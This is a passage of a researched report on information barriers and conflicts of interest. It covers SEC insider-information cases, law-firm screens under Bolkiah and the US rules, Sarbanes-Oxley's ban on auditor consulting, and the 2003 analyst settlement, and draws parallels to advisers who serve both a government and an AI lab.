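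The gap at Virtu lasted fifteen months. As Investment Executive reported, the SEC also alleged that Virtu did not track who opened the data and so can never establish whether its traders used them. A log would have been nearly useless anyway, because with generic passwords it would have shown only the shared username. Virtu settled in December 2025 without admitting the allegations, and the SEC dropped its claims that the firm had misled the public about its safeguards.

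Clients had no practical way to check Virtu's description of its barrier, and they had no right even to regular reports like those ARIA had to give its department.

### Deliberate breaches

The other half of the Morgan Stanley case did not depend on a gap in the rules. From at least June 2018 to August 2021, Pawan Passi, who ran the syndicate desk, and a senior colleague told favoured investors about blocks of shares that sellers had described to them in confidence. The investors sold the shares short, then bought shares from the block to close their positions. This gave Morgan Stanley a ready buyer for part of the block, which reduced its risk and let it bid more aggressively.

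On 19 March 2019, for example, a large shareholder in Invitation Homes, a housing company, emailed Passi at 1.35 pm to invite a bid and thanked him for keeping their discussion confidential. In the same minute, Passi phoned a hedge fund manager in London. The manager called back and they talked for about four minutes. Between 2.10 and 4.03 pm, the fund used swaps to short 950,000 shares. The share price fell by 1.3% over roughly the same period.

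Morgan Stanley then bought 43 million shares and made about $3.4 million reselling them, some to the hedge fund. A 1.3% fall in price on a sale that size comes to about $13 million, though other traders may have caused part of the fall.

In 2021 a shareholder in Star Bulk, a shipping company, told Morgan Stanley that it did not want the market to learn of its plan to sell a block of shares. Passi told an outside investor about the block on 17 May. The investor's firm, which had never traded Star Bulk before, began selling the stock short the same day. Some Morgan Stanley employees had been advising sellers to negotiate privately with the bank because an auction was more likely to leak.

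Both men had taken the bank's annual training on confidential information. The training could remind an honest employee of the rules, but these two already knew them and their desk benefited from the breaches. The bank earned about $138 million from 28 such transactions. It repaid that sum with interest and paid an $83 million penalty. Passi paid $250,000 and accepted bars from the industry, according to the SEC (2024).

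A smaller case in April 2026 followed the same pattern. Rakesh Ahuja was a senior associate at a New York investment firm whose research gave him access to confidential information, including clinical trial data. The SEC alleged that he bought shares in three companies he was researching before they made important announcements. InvestmentNews' *Ex-adviser associate settles SEC insider trading case, pays $143,000* reports that the firm had confidentiality agreements, a written ban on such trades and a process for staff to confirm their compliance.

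He agreed to give up about $65,000 in gains, with interest, and to pay a penalty of the same size. A two-year ban from the industry was probably the heavier punishment. With financial penalties alone, this kind of trading would be profitable on average unless the regulator caught nearly half of the people who tried it.

### Weak procedures and proven leaks

In most of these cases the SEC punished a firm for weak procedures without proving that anyone had used a secret. In footnotes to its orders against Ares and Marathon, the SEC said it need not find an underlying violation. In the Ares case it did not even establish that the director's information was material, and referred throughout to "potential" inside information.

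It makes sense for regulators to penalize weak barriers without proving a leak, because leaks leave so little trace. If they had to prove a leak first, they would seldom act, and firms would have an incentive to keep poor records. But this means a penalty for a weak barrier is not evidence of a leak.

The legal offence can also differ from the practical risk of a leak. Sound Point trades bundles of corporate loans while sitting on committees of lenders. It began checking for inside information before such trades in July 2019 but had no written policy for the checks until July 2022, according to Dean and Burton's *Why a Rare SEC Dismissal May Not Reflect a New Approach*. An unwritten check might stop more leaks than a written one that nobody performs, though it is harder for an outsider to verify and easier for a busy firm to abandon.

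Courts did not test most of the findings. Ares, MIO and Marathon settled without admitting or denying them. The Morgan Stanley findings are firmer because the bank acknowledged the central facts of the tips in an agreement with prosecutors. When Virtu asked a judge to dismiss its case in August 2024, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier decision directly addressed the brokers' safeguards rule, according to the National Law Review. Congress had passed that rule 36 years earlier, but the standard for an adequate barrier still came mainly from settlements and inspections.

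### Why the cases give no rate

Enforcement cases don't show how often barriers fail, because nobody knows what share of leaks the SEC catches. If a regulator penalised three firms a year for leaks, out of a thousand that keep barriers, the number of firms leaking each year would be three if it caught every leak and three hundred if it caught one in a hundred. The statistical studies of bank trading come closer to measuring how often barriers fail, though they can't identify the person responsible.

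The SEC can also find weak procedures more easily than deliberate leaks. It can read a compliance manual and see that the manual has no procedure for creditors' committees. To prove the Invitation Homes tip, it had phone records accurate to the minute and a large trade that began within the hour. If the fund manager had decided not to buy shares that week, the same four-minute call would have looked like routine business. The large number of cases about weak procedures therefore does not show that carelessness is more common than deliberate leaking.

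The SEC's enforcement priorities also change. It brought the Marathon, Morgan Stanley and Silver Point cases within a single year, and all five commissioners voted for the Marathon action. It later abandoned the Silver Point case. In February 2026 its new enforcement director reaffirmed a focus on "core fraud", according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026). If barrier cases become rarer, that may be because the SEC is looking for fewer of them.

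The cases are much better evidence of how barriers fail. Inspectors warned in 2012 about employees on boards and bankruptcy committees, and the SEC later found the same gap at Ares, in trades from 2016, and at Marathon, in trades from 2020. The inspectors had visited brokers, while Ares and Marathon were investment managers, so different parts of the industry had made the same mistake. In each, the rules worked tolerably well when one department held confidential information that another might want, but badly when the person who had the information, or someone he spoke to every day, also helped decide what to buy.

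Inspections of randomly chosen firms could show how common barrier failures are, or at least how common weak procedures are. The 2012 inspections came closest to this, but the SEC's summary lists each problem as occurring at "some" firms and gives no counts.

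## Do screens inside law firms protect clients?

At Ares and Marathon, people who might have known a secret stayed close to the decisions it affected. Law firms face the same problem when a lawyer changes jobs. Suppose a lawyer spends two years defending a drug company against patients' claims, then joins the firm that represents the patients. She knows which claims worry the company and how much it would pay to settle. She still has a duty to keep this confidential, but it would help her new colleagues.

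A law firm's barrier is usually called a screen. It keeps the new lawyer from working on the patients' case, opening its files or discussing it with the colleagues who handle it. Without a screen, the firm might have to turn her away or drop the patients, who would then lose the lawyers they had chosen. The drug company gains nothing from the screen and has to trust a firm that is suing it. Courts and bar associations have therefore had to decide when a former client must accept a screen.

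### The Bolkiah case

The leading English case is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The case involved accountants, but they had done much of the work of lawyers, and the judges held them to the same standard.

Prince Jefri, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, chaired the agency that managed the country's reserves. Between 1996 and 1998, KPMG's forensic accountants helped him with a major lawsuit. They interviewed witnesses, suggested questions for cross-examination, and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it for him. KPMG assigned 168 people to his affairs and earned about £4.6 million.

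KPMG had also audited the agency since 1983. After the lawsuit settled in March 1998, the prince lost his post, and in July the agency asked KPMG to trace large sums that had left its funds. The work might lead to civil or criminal proceedings against him. KPMG took the job without telling him because it considered him a former client.

KPMG started building a barrier the day after the agency approached it. It barred anyone who held the prince's secrets from the new project, and gave the team separate computer servers and a restricted room in another building. KPMG's solicitors already had the records of his lawsuit, and KPMG deleted its electronic copies. About 50 people worked on the new project, 11 of whom had previously worked for the prince. KPMG said that none of the 11 knew anything confidential. Its solicitors interviewed the whole team, and everyone they interviewed swore that they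 knew nothing confidential. The solicitors also reached 146 people who had worked for the prince, all of whom said they had kept his affairs within their team. They could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

KPMG's barrier was more thorough than most of those in the SEC's cases, but the Lords still ordered the firm to stop work on the investigation, without finding that anyone had leaked anything. A risk of a leak was enough if it was real and "not merely fanciful or theoretical", even if it was not substantial. Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, assumed that "information moves within a firm" unless the firm takes special measures. Once the prince had shown that KPMG held relevant secrets, Lord Millett required KPMG to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that its barrier would work.

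Under the Bolkiah test, a lack of evidence hurts the firm, whereas in the Silver Point case the SEC's failure to find evidence of a tip helped it. Lord Hope's reason was that once a secret has leaked, the former client may struggle to prove who passed it on, when and to whom.

KPMG lost partly because both teams came from the same department. Its members were used to working together and sharing expertise. Because they moved on and off projects, many more people might know something confidential than were working on a project at any one time. Lord Millett thought it would be easier to separate an audit department from a tax department, because the two often had different offices and exchanged few staff. The injunction allowed KPMG to continue auditing the agency.

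The other weakness was that KPMG had built the barrier for the occasion. Quick (1999), in *Big Five*, reported for accountants at the time that Lord Millett wanted a barrier to be "an established part of the organisational structure". A court can examine an established barrier's records and habits from before the dispute, but for a barrier built in a week it must rely mainly on sworn statements from the people the barrier is supposed to restrain. Quick also reported that lawyers doubted whether a large firm could ever meet the standard within a forensic department, since the features of a good barrier included separate dining areas.

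### How courts have applied the test

Firms can pass the test, but it is demanding. In 2014 a judge barred White & Case from acting for a client, Mr Pinchuk, because the firm could not show that there was no real risk of former clients' secrets reaching him. According to Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the former clients, the judge refused to weigh the harm Mr Pinchuk would suffer by losing his lawyers. Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2014) called the judge's remarks on barriers "unflattering to solicitors".

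In December 2021, Simmons & Simmons began preparing a claim for one bank. In March 2022, another of its teams began advising the bank that the claim was against. The firm's conflict check had found the problem, but the partner responsible missed the report in his inbox, according to the High Court's judgment in *The Bank of London Group Limited v Simmons & Simmons LLP* (2022). There was no barrier for about five months because neither team knew that it needed one.

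Simmons & Simmons put up a barrier once it discovered the mistake. The judge accepted it and gave considerable weight to the solicitors' own statements, according to CMS's *High Court refuses to restrain city firm from acting against former client*. CMS, which represented the firm, argues that barriers have become much more sophisticated since Bolkiah. The judgment only weakly supports that claim, because the advice had cost only £5,435 and the judge was not persuaded that anything the firm had learned was relevant to the dispute. It shows that a court may accept a barrier set up for a particular case when little is at stake.

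A law firm has less to prove if the person complaining was never its client. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered a firm that had settled a case against a glassware company and was now acting for another defendant against the same company. The company had to prove that the barrier did not work, according to Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall*. The trial judge reasoned that people tell their own lawyers everything in confidence but are more guarded with an opponent.

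A government that shows an adviser its draft rules is more like a law firm's client than the opposing party, because it shares them so that she can help. If the Bolkiah test applied, her lab would have to prove that its barrier worked. In Clifford's case, the published safeguards did not require Anthropic to prove anything.

### A leak that came to light

The High Court's *A Corporation v Firm B & Anor* (2025) describes an actual leak, which is rare in these judgments. The judge disguised the parties' names. Mr W, a partner in a law firm's London office, was acting for a ship's buyer in a confidential arbitration against the seller. A colleague in the firm's Asian office was acting for the buyer of a second ship in a similar claim against a company with the same owner as the first seller.

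Mr W put a barrier on the first file so that the Asian office could not open it. But he could pass on information when he thought it appropriate, and he had also worked on the second case. He told his colleague the terms of a settlement offer from the first seller, which the firm conceded in court was a breach of confidence. The judge did not regard him as careless. Mr W had raised the duty of confidence at the outset and had withheld every document the seller had produced.

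The firm's barrier therefore kept colleagues out of the file but left Mr W to judge what they could know. The later clean-up also depended on him. He and a colleague searched the second file and deleted the emails about the first case, and the judge doubted that anyone new to the dispute could have done this well. To establish what other information had crossed the barrier, the court relied largely on Mr W's witness statements, which became more detailed as the case went on.

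The judge refused to remove the firm. The second buyer already knew about the offer, had little use for that knowledge, and would have lost its chosen lawyers if the firm had been removed. An injunction can't undo the disclosure of a secret, which is a good reason to judge a barrier before anyone relies on it.

### The American rules

American bar rules generally treat one lawyer's conflict of interest as the whole firm's. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest General Rule* (2023) is a model that states can adopt or change. Since 2009 it has allowed a firm to screen a newly arrived lawyer without the consent of the lawyer's former client. The firm must screen the lawyer promptly, give her no part of the fee from the case, and send the former client a written description of the screen. If the client asks, the lawyer and a partner must certify at reasonable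 intervals that they are complying.

The fee rule addresses the screened lawyer's motive, which the rest of the screen does not. Ares's director had no such separation between what he knew and what his firm might earn from it.

States differ over how far to trust screens:

- Texas lets a firm screen a lawyer for conflicts from her previous firm if it does so in time and gives her no share of the fee, according to Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct*.
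- North Carolina expects the firm to notify the former client as soon as practicable and to describe the screen, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest General Rule*.
- California allows a screen without consent only if the lawyer did not substantially participate in the earlier matter. Its ethics committee has also listed six mandatory elements for such a screen, as Bernabe, a law professor, reports.
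- New Hampshire has no exception for screens in the paragraph that extends one lawyer's conflict to her whole firm, as the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* shows.

Illinois accepts screens only for lawyers who join a firm from elsewhere. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* summarises an opinion that a firm can't use a screen to protect its existing members from one another's conflicts. Two colleagues therefore can't rely on a screen to serve both sides at once.

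#### Lawyers who leave government

A separate model rule, 1.11, covers lawyers who move between government and private practice, the closest legal parallel to moving between a government and an AI lab. North Carolina's version, the State Bar's *Rule 1.11 Special Conflicts of Interest for Former and Current Government Officers*, bars a former official from representing a client in a matter in which she took part "personally and substantially" for the government, unless the agency consents in writing. Her new firm can still take the work if it screens her, gives her none of the fee and notifies the agency. The rule also covers lawyers whose government job was not a legal one, according to Ratnaswamy's *Special Conflicts of Interest for Former and Current Government Officers and Employees*.

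Lawyers returning from government could use screens long before the 2009 change. The federal appeals court in New York has accepted them since at least 1980, according to New York Legal Ethics. The usual argument for screens is that if one former official could disqualify an entire firm, few firms would hire former officials, and fewer lawyers would risk working in government. Kupor made much the same argument for the Tech Force.

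The rule also protects people whose secrets the government holds. Under the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.11 Special Conflicts of Interest for Former and Current Government Officers*, a lawyer who obtained confidential government information about a person cannot later represent a private client against that person. A similar rule would bar an adviser who had read a rival lab's test results from helping her own lab in a dispute with the rival.

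But the model rule would cover much less of what an AI adviser does, because it defines a matter as something like a contract, an investigation or a lawsuit involving specific parties. A lawyer who helped draft general rules on model testing could usually leave and advise a lab on them the next day. She would still have to keep the government's secrets, but she would not need to be screened.

### What research can show about screens

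There is very little research on whether screens work. The largest study is by the sociologist Susan Shapiro. *Everests of the Mundane* (Shapiro, 2000) draws on interviews with 128 law firms across Illinois, from large Chicago practices to the only firm in a small town. Her book *Tangled Loyalties* (Shapiro, 2002) describes how firms find, judge and resolve conflicts. It is good evidence about what firms do, and especially about how much a conflict check depends on a firm's size and setting.

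But interviews are poor evidence about leaks. A lawyer who has leaked a secret has good reason not to tell a researcher, and one who leaked by accident may not know. The firms also described their own procedures, and a former client might have described them differently.

Shapiro (2003), in *If it Ain't Broke…*, argued that the people rewriting the bar association's model rules had a similar problem. They had consulted widely, but the lawyers they heard from had volunteered and were unrepresentative of the profession. Even a rule-maker who heard from hundreds of lawyers could therefore have misjudged whether screens were working. No later study appears to measure how often screens leak.

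The methods economists used on banks don't transfer easily to law firms, because a leak in a law firm leaves no dated trade to examine. A lawyer who learns that the other side would settle for £2 million might hold out a little longer. Nobody outside the negotiation would see this, and her firm could say she had bargained well. Cases also differ too much to make a convincing comparison group.

Court judgments don't show whether screens work. Most of them concern a future risk, so when a court grants an injunction, nobody finds out whether the screen would have worked. When a court refuses one, the firm carries on and the former client usually has no way to check. Cases also reach court only when the former client finds out about the conflict and can afford to sue.

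Clients' choices offer some indirect evidence. The economists John Asker and Alexander Ljungqvist reported in 2010 that direct competitors tend to avoid sharing an investment bank, which they attributed to fear that the bank would disclose confidential information to the rival. Large banks tell clients that internal barriers protect them, so the avoidance suggests that some well-informed clients don't fully trust the barriers.

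That is evidence of distrust, which may be excessive. A company might also avoid its rival's bank because it fears getting worse advice or less attention, which a perfect barrier would not fix. These companies could go elsewhere, but a lab that must submit test results to a government cannot do so if the government's adviser works for a competitor.

### The lawyer who knows must stay out

A screen lets the rest of a firm take on a new matter by keeping the lawyer who holds confidential information off it. The rules on screens differ, but none lets her work on the matter merely by promising to ignore what she knows.

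In an English case, Sadhana Soni, a solicitor with her own firm, acted in proceedings against a property company where she had been the in-house lawyer for 11 months. The High Court stopped her, according to Legal Futures' *High Court grants injunction to stop former in-house solicitor acting against ex-employer*. The judge thought she might use confidential information subconsciously even if she was alert to the danger of disclosing it, so he did not have to doubt her honesty. No screen could have helped, because the lawyer who had the information was also the one acting against the company.

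Courts allow lawyers to carry their experience from one case to another. In the 2025 shipping case, the High Court accepted that specialists inevitably learn how particular opponents litigate and how particular arbitrators think, and can use that knowledge later. The judge admitted that the distinction between experience and secrets is "not an easy line to articulate". An adviser's knowledge of how officials think about testing would be experience, but the date of a new rule would be a secret. After a year on the panel, she might find it hard to say which of the two she was relying on.

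Stricter rules apply when both clients are current. Lord Millett explained in Bolkiah that a lawyer cannot act for one client while her partner acts for another with opposing interests, unless both clients consent. The objection is that the firm owes loyalty to both clients and can't give it fully to either, even if no secrets are at risk. Lawyers' rules do not treat a screen as a cure for this conflict, which is closer to biased advice than to leaked secrets. The North Carolina State Bar also warns that some conflicts are too severe for a client to waive.

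Maya holds both roles at once. If she were a lawyer, her government and her lab would each have to agree to this, knowing what the other role involved. If she left the panel first, a law firm's screen would keep her away from any lab work that the panel's secrets might affect. That would include deciding when to release the next model, which is a large part of the job she would return to.

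## Why did Sarbanes-Oxley ban combined roles, and did the ban help?

An audit firm checks a company's accounts and tells shareholders whether they are fair. The company pays for the audit, but the investors who depend on it never meet the auditor, so the firm can't ask them to accept a conflict of interest the way a law firm can ask two clients. Until 2002 many American companies also paid their auditors for consulting. That year the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from doing much of this work for companies they audit, separating the roles instead of managing the conflict. Researchers have since compared audits from before and after the ban.

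### How consulting fees could tilt an audit

Suppose an audit partner finds that a company has counted some of next January's sales in this year's profit. Her firm earns $1 million a year from the audit and $3 million from advising the company on its computer systems. If the company sacked its auditor over the dispute, investors would notice and ask why, but it could cancel the computer contract quietly. The partner knows this, and she receives a share of her firm's profit. She may sincerely conclude that the January sales belong in this year's profit. Psychologists have studied this kind of drift in judgment in experiments on auditors.

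When an audit firm also sells consulting to a company it audits, the audit partner has a conflict of interest even if no secret leaks, so an information barrier would have nothing to stop. Putting the auditors and the consultants in separate offices would not change her share of the profit. It would also block the main benefit firms claimed for combining the two roles, that auditors learn about a company from colleagues who work inside it. A barrier might have kept McKinsey's consultants from knowing where their firm's interest lay, but it could not have done so for the audit partner, because from February 2001 American companies had to publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. Audit firms can leak too, as PwC did with the Australian government's tax plans, but Congress was mainly worried about bias.

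Congress first considered limiting auditors' other services in the 1970s, and the issue became more pressing in the 1990s. Between 1993 and 1999, the use of non-audit services grew by 26% a year, compared with 9% for audits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. Lisic, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?*, note that people sometimes called the audit a "loss leader", a cheap service that helped a firm win more profitable consulting work.

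In November 2000 the SEC barred auditors from selling their audit clients a few services, such as bookkeeping, and made companies disclose the fees they paid their auditors. It had relied on data suggesting that only a little over a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditor. The first disclosures, in 2001, showed that far more did.

Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy that December, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Powers report, by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had also billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of off-the-books partnerships that Enron used to make its accounts look better. Andersen was therefore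 auditing transactions it had advised on.

As members of Congress drafted their bills, the Congressional Research Service (2002) told them that "one important question" was whether consulting for Enron had compromised Andersen's independence. Nobody could answer it for certain, because the $25 million audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy, and Andersen might have approved the accounts without any consulting work. But Congress did not have to settle the question. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, disclosed a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud, and the act passed almost unanimously the next month.

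### What the act forbids

Section 201 forbids an accounting firm to provide these services to a public company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping and other work on the company's accounting records;
- designing or installing its financial information systems;
- appraisals, valuations and opinions on whether the price of a deal is fair;
- actuarial work, such as estimating pension liabilities;
- running its internal audit department;
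- management or human resources functions;
- acting as its broker, investment adviser or investment bank;
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit.

The act also lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator it created, add to the list. Most of the banned services would have the auditor checking its own firm's work or acting as part of the company's management. A firm that had valued a client's oil fields, for example, would later have to audit its own valuation.

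The act lets auditors sell their audit clients other services if the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves them in advance. These include due diligence on acquisitions, forensic investigations, pension advice and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, tax work. The firm can also sell any of the banned services to companies it does not audit. The act therefore separates the two roles for each client without breaking up the firms.

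Section 206 adds a cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit during the year before the current audit began. Without the rule, a new finance chief could be audited by former colleagues who trust her, and she would know which accounts they usually check. The rule also gives an auditor less reason to please a client in the hope of a job there.

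A one-year wait is short, though. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen about ten years before the collapse, so the rule would not have affected him. The act also left the basic conflict in place, because companies still pay their auditors. It did move responsibility for hiring and paying auditors from managers to the audit committee.

### Did consulting fees damage audits?

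The fee disclosures gave researchers their first large set of data. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined the filings of 3,074 non-financial companies from the first few months of the rule for signs that managers had used accounting judgements to reach a profit target. One sign was profit that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Another was large discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from managers' estimates rather than cash and that the company's size and growth don't explain.

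Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work showed more of both signs, while companies that paid more for the audit itself showed less of both. Share prices also tended to fall slightly on the day a company disclosed high non-audit fees. The results fit the theory that consulting fees made auditors lenient.

These results also fit a more innocent explanation, because a company that is growing fast or reorganising may buy a lot of advice and have unusual accounts for the same reason. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the analysis after adjusting accruals for each company's financial performance. They found no reliable link between the fees and either accruals that raised profit or meeting analysts' forecasts. The original result depended heavily on how the researchers had measured accruals.

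When a company might not survive the next year, its auditor should add a going-concern warning to the audit report. The decision is the auditor's alone, and managers hate these warnings because they frighten lenders. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors with high non-audit fees were no less likely to give the warning. They suggested that an audit firm has more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than it can gain by pleasing one client.

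That argument is stronger for a firm than for the partners who run a single account. Enron was one of Andersen's thousands of clients, but it was most of the job for the partners who served it. Failing to warn of bankruptcy is also the mistake most likely to bring a lawsuit, so auditors may be strict about those warnings and lenient about smaller matters. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that studies found no effect because going-concern warnings and accruals are too crude to detect impaired audits.

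A restatement is a more direct sign of a bad audit, because the company has had to correct accounts that its auditor approved. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compares companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. It uses fees for each type of service, in more detail than the public filings gave.

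The results only partly supported Congress. Companies that paid their auditor to install financial systems or run internal audits, both of which the act bans, were not significantly more likely to restate their accounts. Companies that bought services outside the main categories from their auditor were somewhat more likely to restate. Those that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often, which Kinney and colleagues took as a sign that the auditor gained something useful from the tax work. Larger companies accounted for most of these differences.

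### The case for letting auditors consult

The tax result supports the firms' main argument against a ban, which is that what a firm learns from its other work for a client can improve the audit. Economists call this knowledge spillover. A consultant who has installed a company's stock-control system knows where it miscounts, and can tell the auditor which warehouses to check first. An auditor whose firm does no other work for the company might never find the problem. If so, a ban removes a source of bias but also leaves auditors less informed.

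In an Australian study by Geiger, Basioudis and De Lange, auditors who earned more from a distressed client's non-audit work gave fewer going-concern warnings. It is hard to tell whether they were protecting their fees or knew the company well enough to avoid false alarms.

Disclosing auditors' fees was a less drastic alternative to the ban. *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality* found some evidence that independent auditors improved the quality of reported profits, but concluded that disclosure had already achieved whatever regulation could. By this account, investors were already punishing companies with conflicted auditors, and the ban also prohibited some harmless arrangements.

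### Audits before and after the ban

Lisic and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of the years before and after the ban. They used the trade magazine Accounting Today's annual lists of the 100 largest American accounting firms, which break down each firm's revenue. For 2000 to 2013, they compared the share of a firm's revenue from consulting with how often its audit clients later had to restate their accounts.

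Before the act, clients of audit firms that depended more on consulting were more likely to have misstated their accounts. After it, the researchers found no statistically significant link, and their estimates suggested that any remaining effect was small. Before the act, these clients' share prices also reacted less to surprises in reported profit, which suggests that investors trusted the figures less, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

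Ernst & Young, KPMG, Andersen and PwC sold or spun off their consulting practices between 2000 and 2002. The three that survived later rebuilt them and mainly served companies they did not audit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4* (2020). Deloitte, which had kept its own practice, bought part of KPMG's old one in 2009. Accounting Today's *Governance and leadership dynamics in accounting firms needs scrutiny* reported that by 2023 the four largest firms earned an average of 49% of their revenue from consulting and 27% from audits. So consulting on this scale does not seem to have harmed audits much once the money came mainly from companies the firms did not audit.

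Among other changes, Sarbanes-Oxley also introduced regular inspections of audit firms and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts under threat of criminal penalties. Either change could have improved audits without the ban, so comparing the years before and after the act can't isolate the ban's effect.

Lisic and colleagues also found that, after the act, companies that bought more of the still-permitted advisory services from their own auditor, excluding tax work, were more likely to misstate their accounts. Investors responded less to those companies' profit announcements. Inspections and certification applied to all public companies, so they can't explain why the ones that kept buying advice did worse. The result is what one would expect if consulting for audit clients made audits worse, though troubled companies may simply buy more advice. The finding also weakens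 the case for relying on disclosure, since companies were publishing what they paid their auditors throughout these years.

Beardsley, Lassila and Omer found a similar problem in 561 local audit offices between 2004 and 2013. According to Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements*, offices whose audit fees fell put more effort into selling other services, and their clients then restated their financial statements more often.

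Audit firms have lost less expertise from the ban than its opponents feared. A firm can build expertise by advising companies it does not audit, then lend those consultants to its audit teams as specialists, as Deloitte and PwC say they do. It loses only what the consultants would have learned by advising the audit client itself.

The loss of choice may matter more. Only a few firms can audit a large multinational, and a firm that has recently done banned work for a company can't simply take over its audit. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in June 2026 that a company's audit committee had told him the rules left it with no choice of auditor (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). The SEC is reviewing its independence rules and updating its guidance, but Hohl denied that it means to weaken them. A month earlier, he said the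 audit regulator could revise or rescind its own older ethics rules because the SEC's were enough (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*). Neither step would repeal section 201, which only Congress can do.

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Investment banks had a similar conflict of interest. A bank's analysts advise investors on which shares to buy, while its bankers compete to earn fees from the companies that issue them. During the dot-com boom, analysts praised their banks' clients and companies the banks wanted as clients. The barriers that banks had built since Merrill Lynch's settlement in 1968 kept bankers' secrets from the sales staff, but did not protect an analyst from pressure by a banker who wanted a more favorable report.

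In April 2003 ten large firms settled with American regulators for about $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Two more joined in 2004. The banks could keep both businesses but had to put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments. Other terms dealt with the analysts' motives:

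- senior managers set the research budget without the bankers' input;
- bankers had no say in analysts' appraisals, and analysts' pay could not depend on banking revenue;
- analysts could not help to pitch for banking business or market a share offering;
- bankers had no say in which companies analysts covered.

Dick Grasso, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, summed up the settlement's aim as "a banker is a banker and an analyst is an analyst". The settlement therefore barred one person from holding both roles but let one firm employ people in both.

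Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, studied the settlement together with new rules that the brokers' own regulators imposed on the whole industry. Afterwards, analysts whose bank had a relationship with a company were no more likely than others to recommend its shares, but they remained more reluctant to issue a negative recommendation. Recommendations overall also became less informative, as many brokers moved from five ratings to three and gave far more neutral and negative ones.

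In *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) separated the 12 banks in the settlement from the rest. They measured how far each analyst's recommendations between 1998 and 2009 were from the typical recommendation for the same company. For example, an underwriter's analyst who rated a share "buy" when most analysts rated it "hold" was one step more optimistic than the typical recommendation. They also counted more kinds of business relationship than earlier studies had, including debt issues and advice on mergers.

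At the 12 banks, the extra optimism towards clients fell by as much as 81% after the settlement and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, which were subject to the new industry rules but not to the settlement, so the rules alone seem to have done little.

The settlement combined fines, publicity, structural changes and outside monitors, and it's unclear from the study which mattered most. Regulators had already caught the 12 banks once, and Corwin and colleagues emphasise the higher expected cost of being caught again. Culture may have mattered too. Larocque notes that the bias remaining at these banks came from analysts who had been there before the settlement, while those hired later showed none. At the other banks, analysts from before and after the settlement were equally biased.

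Separating analysts from bankers did not remove every motive for bias. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks, and so may one day work for a company they write about. When a bank might hire them, their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic, which made the last forecast easier for the bank to beat. They did not treat other banks this way. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. An adviser who hopes a lab will hire her later can have the same motive without holding two jobs.

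#### Regulators loosen the terms

By 2012 most people in the industry thought the reforms had worked, although some told the GAO, the congressional audit agency, that firms could get around certain restrictions. Regulators cited the small number of enforcement cases as evidence of success, but that evidence is as weak here as it is for leaks.

The settlement's strictest remaining term required a chaperone, usually from legal or compliance, for communications between analysts and bankers. In 2025 the banks asked to end the remaining conditions. The SEC agreed on 5 December (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal judge approved the change in Morgan Stanley's case on 16 December, according to a record at NYU School of Law.

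Rule 2241 remains in force. FINRA, the brokers' regulator that succeeded the NASD, adopted it in 2015. Cook, who runs FINRA and is therefore defending his own organization's rule, argues in *Time to Move On* that it is an adequate replacement. The rule covers more than 250 firms besides those in the settlement. It still bars bankers from supervising analysts, reviewing their draft reports or influencing their pay, and it requires information barriers. But it lets each firm decide when a conversation needs a chaperone, which Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) calls a principles-based approach.

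Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again. He pointed to an analyst outside the settlement who had improperly sought business for his bank in 2014. Cook replied that analysts at several of the settling banks had done the same over the same share offering, so the chaperones had not stopped them. Cook's example shows that the settlement could fail, but not that chaperones were useless, because nobody knows how many analysts would have broken the rules without them.

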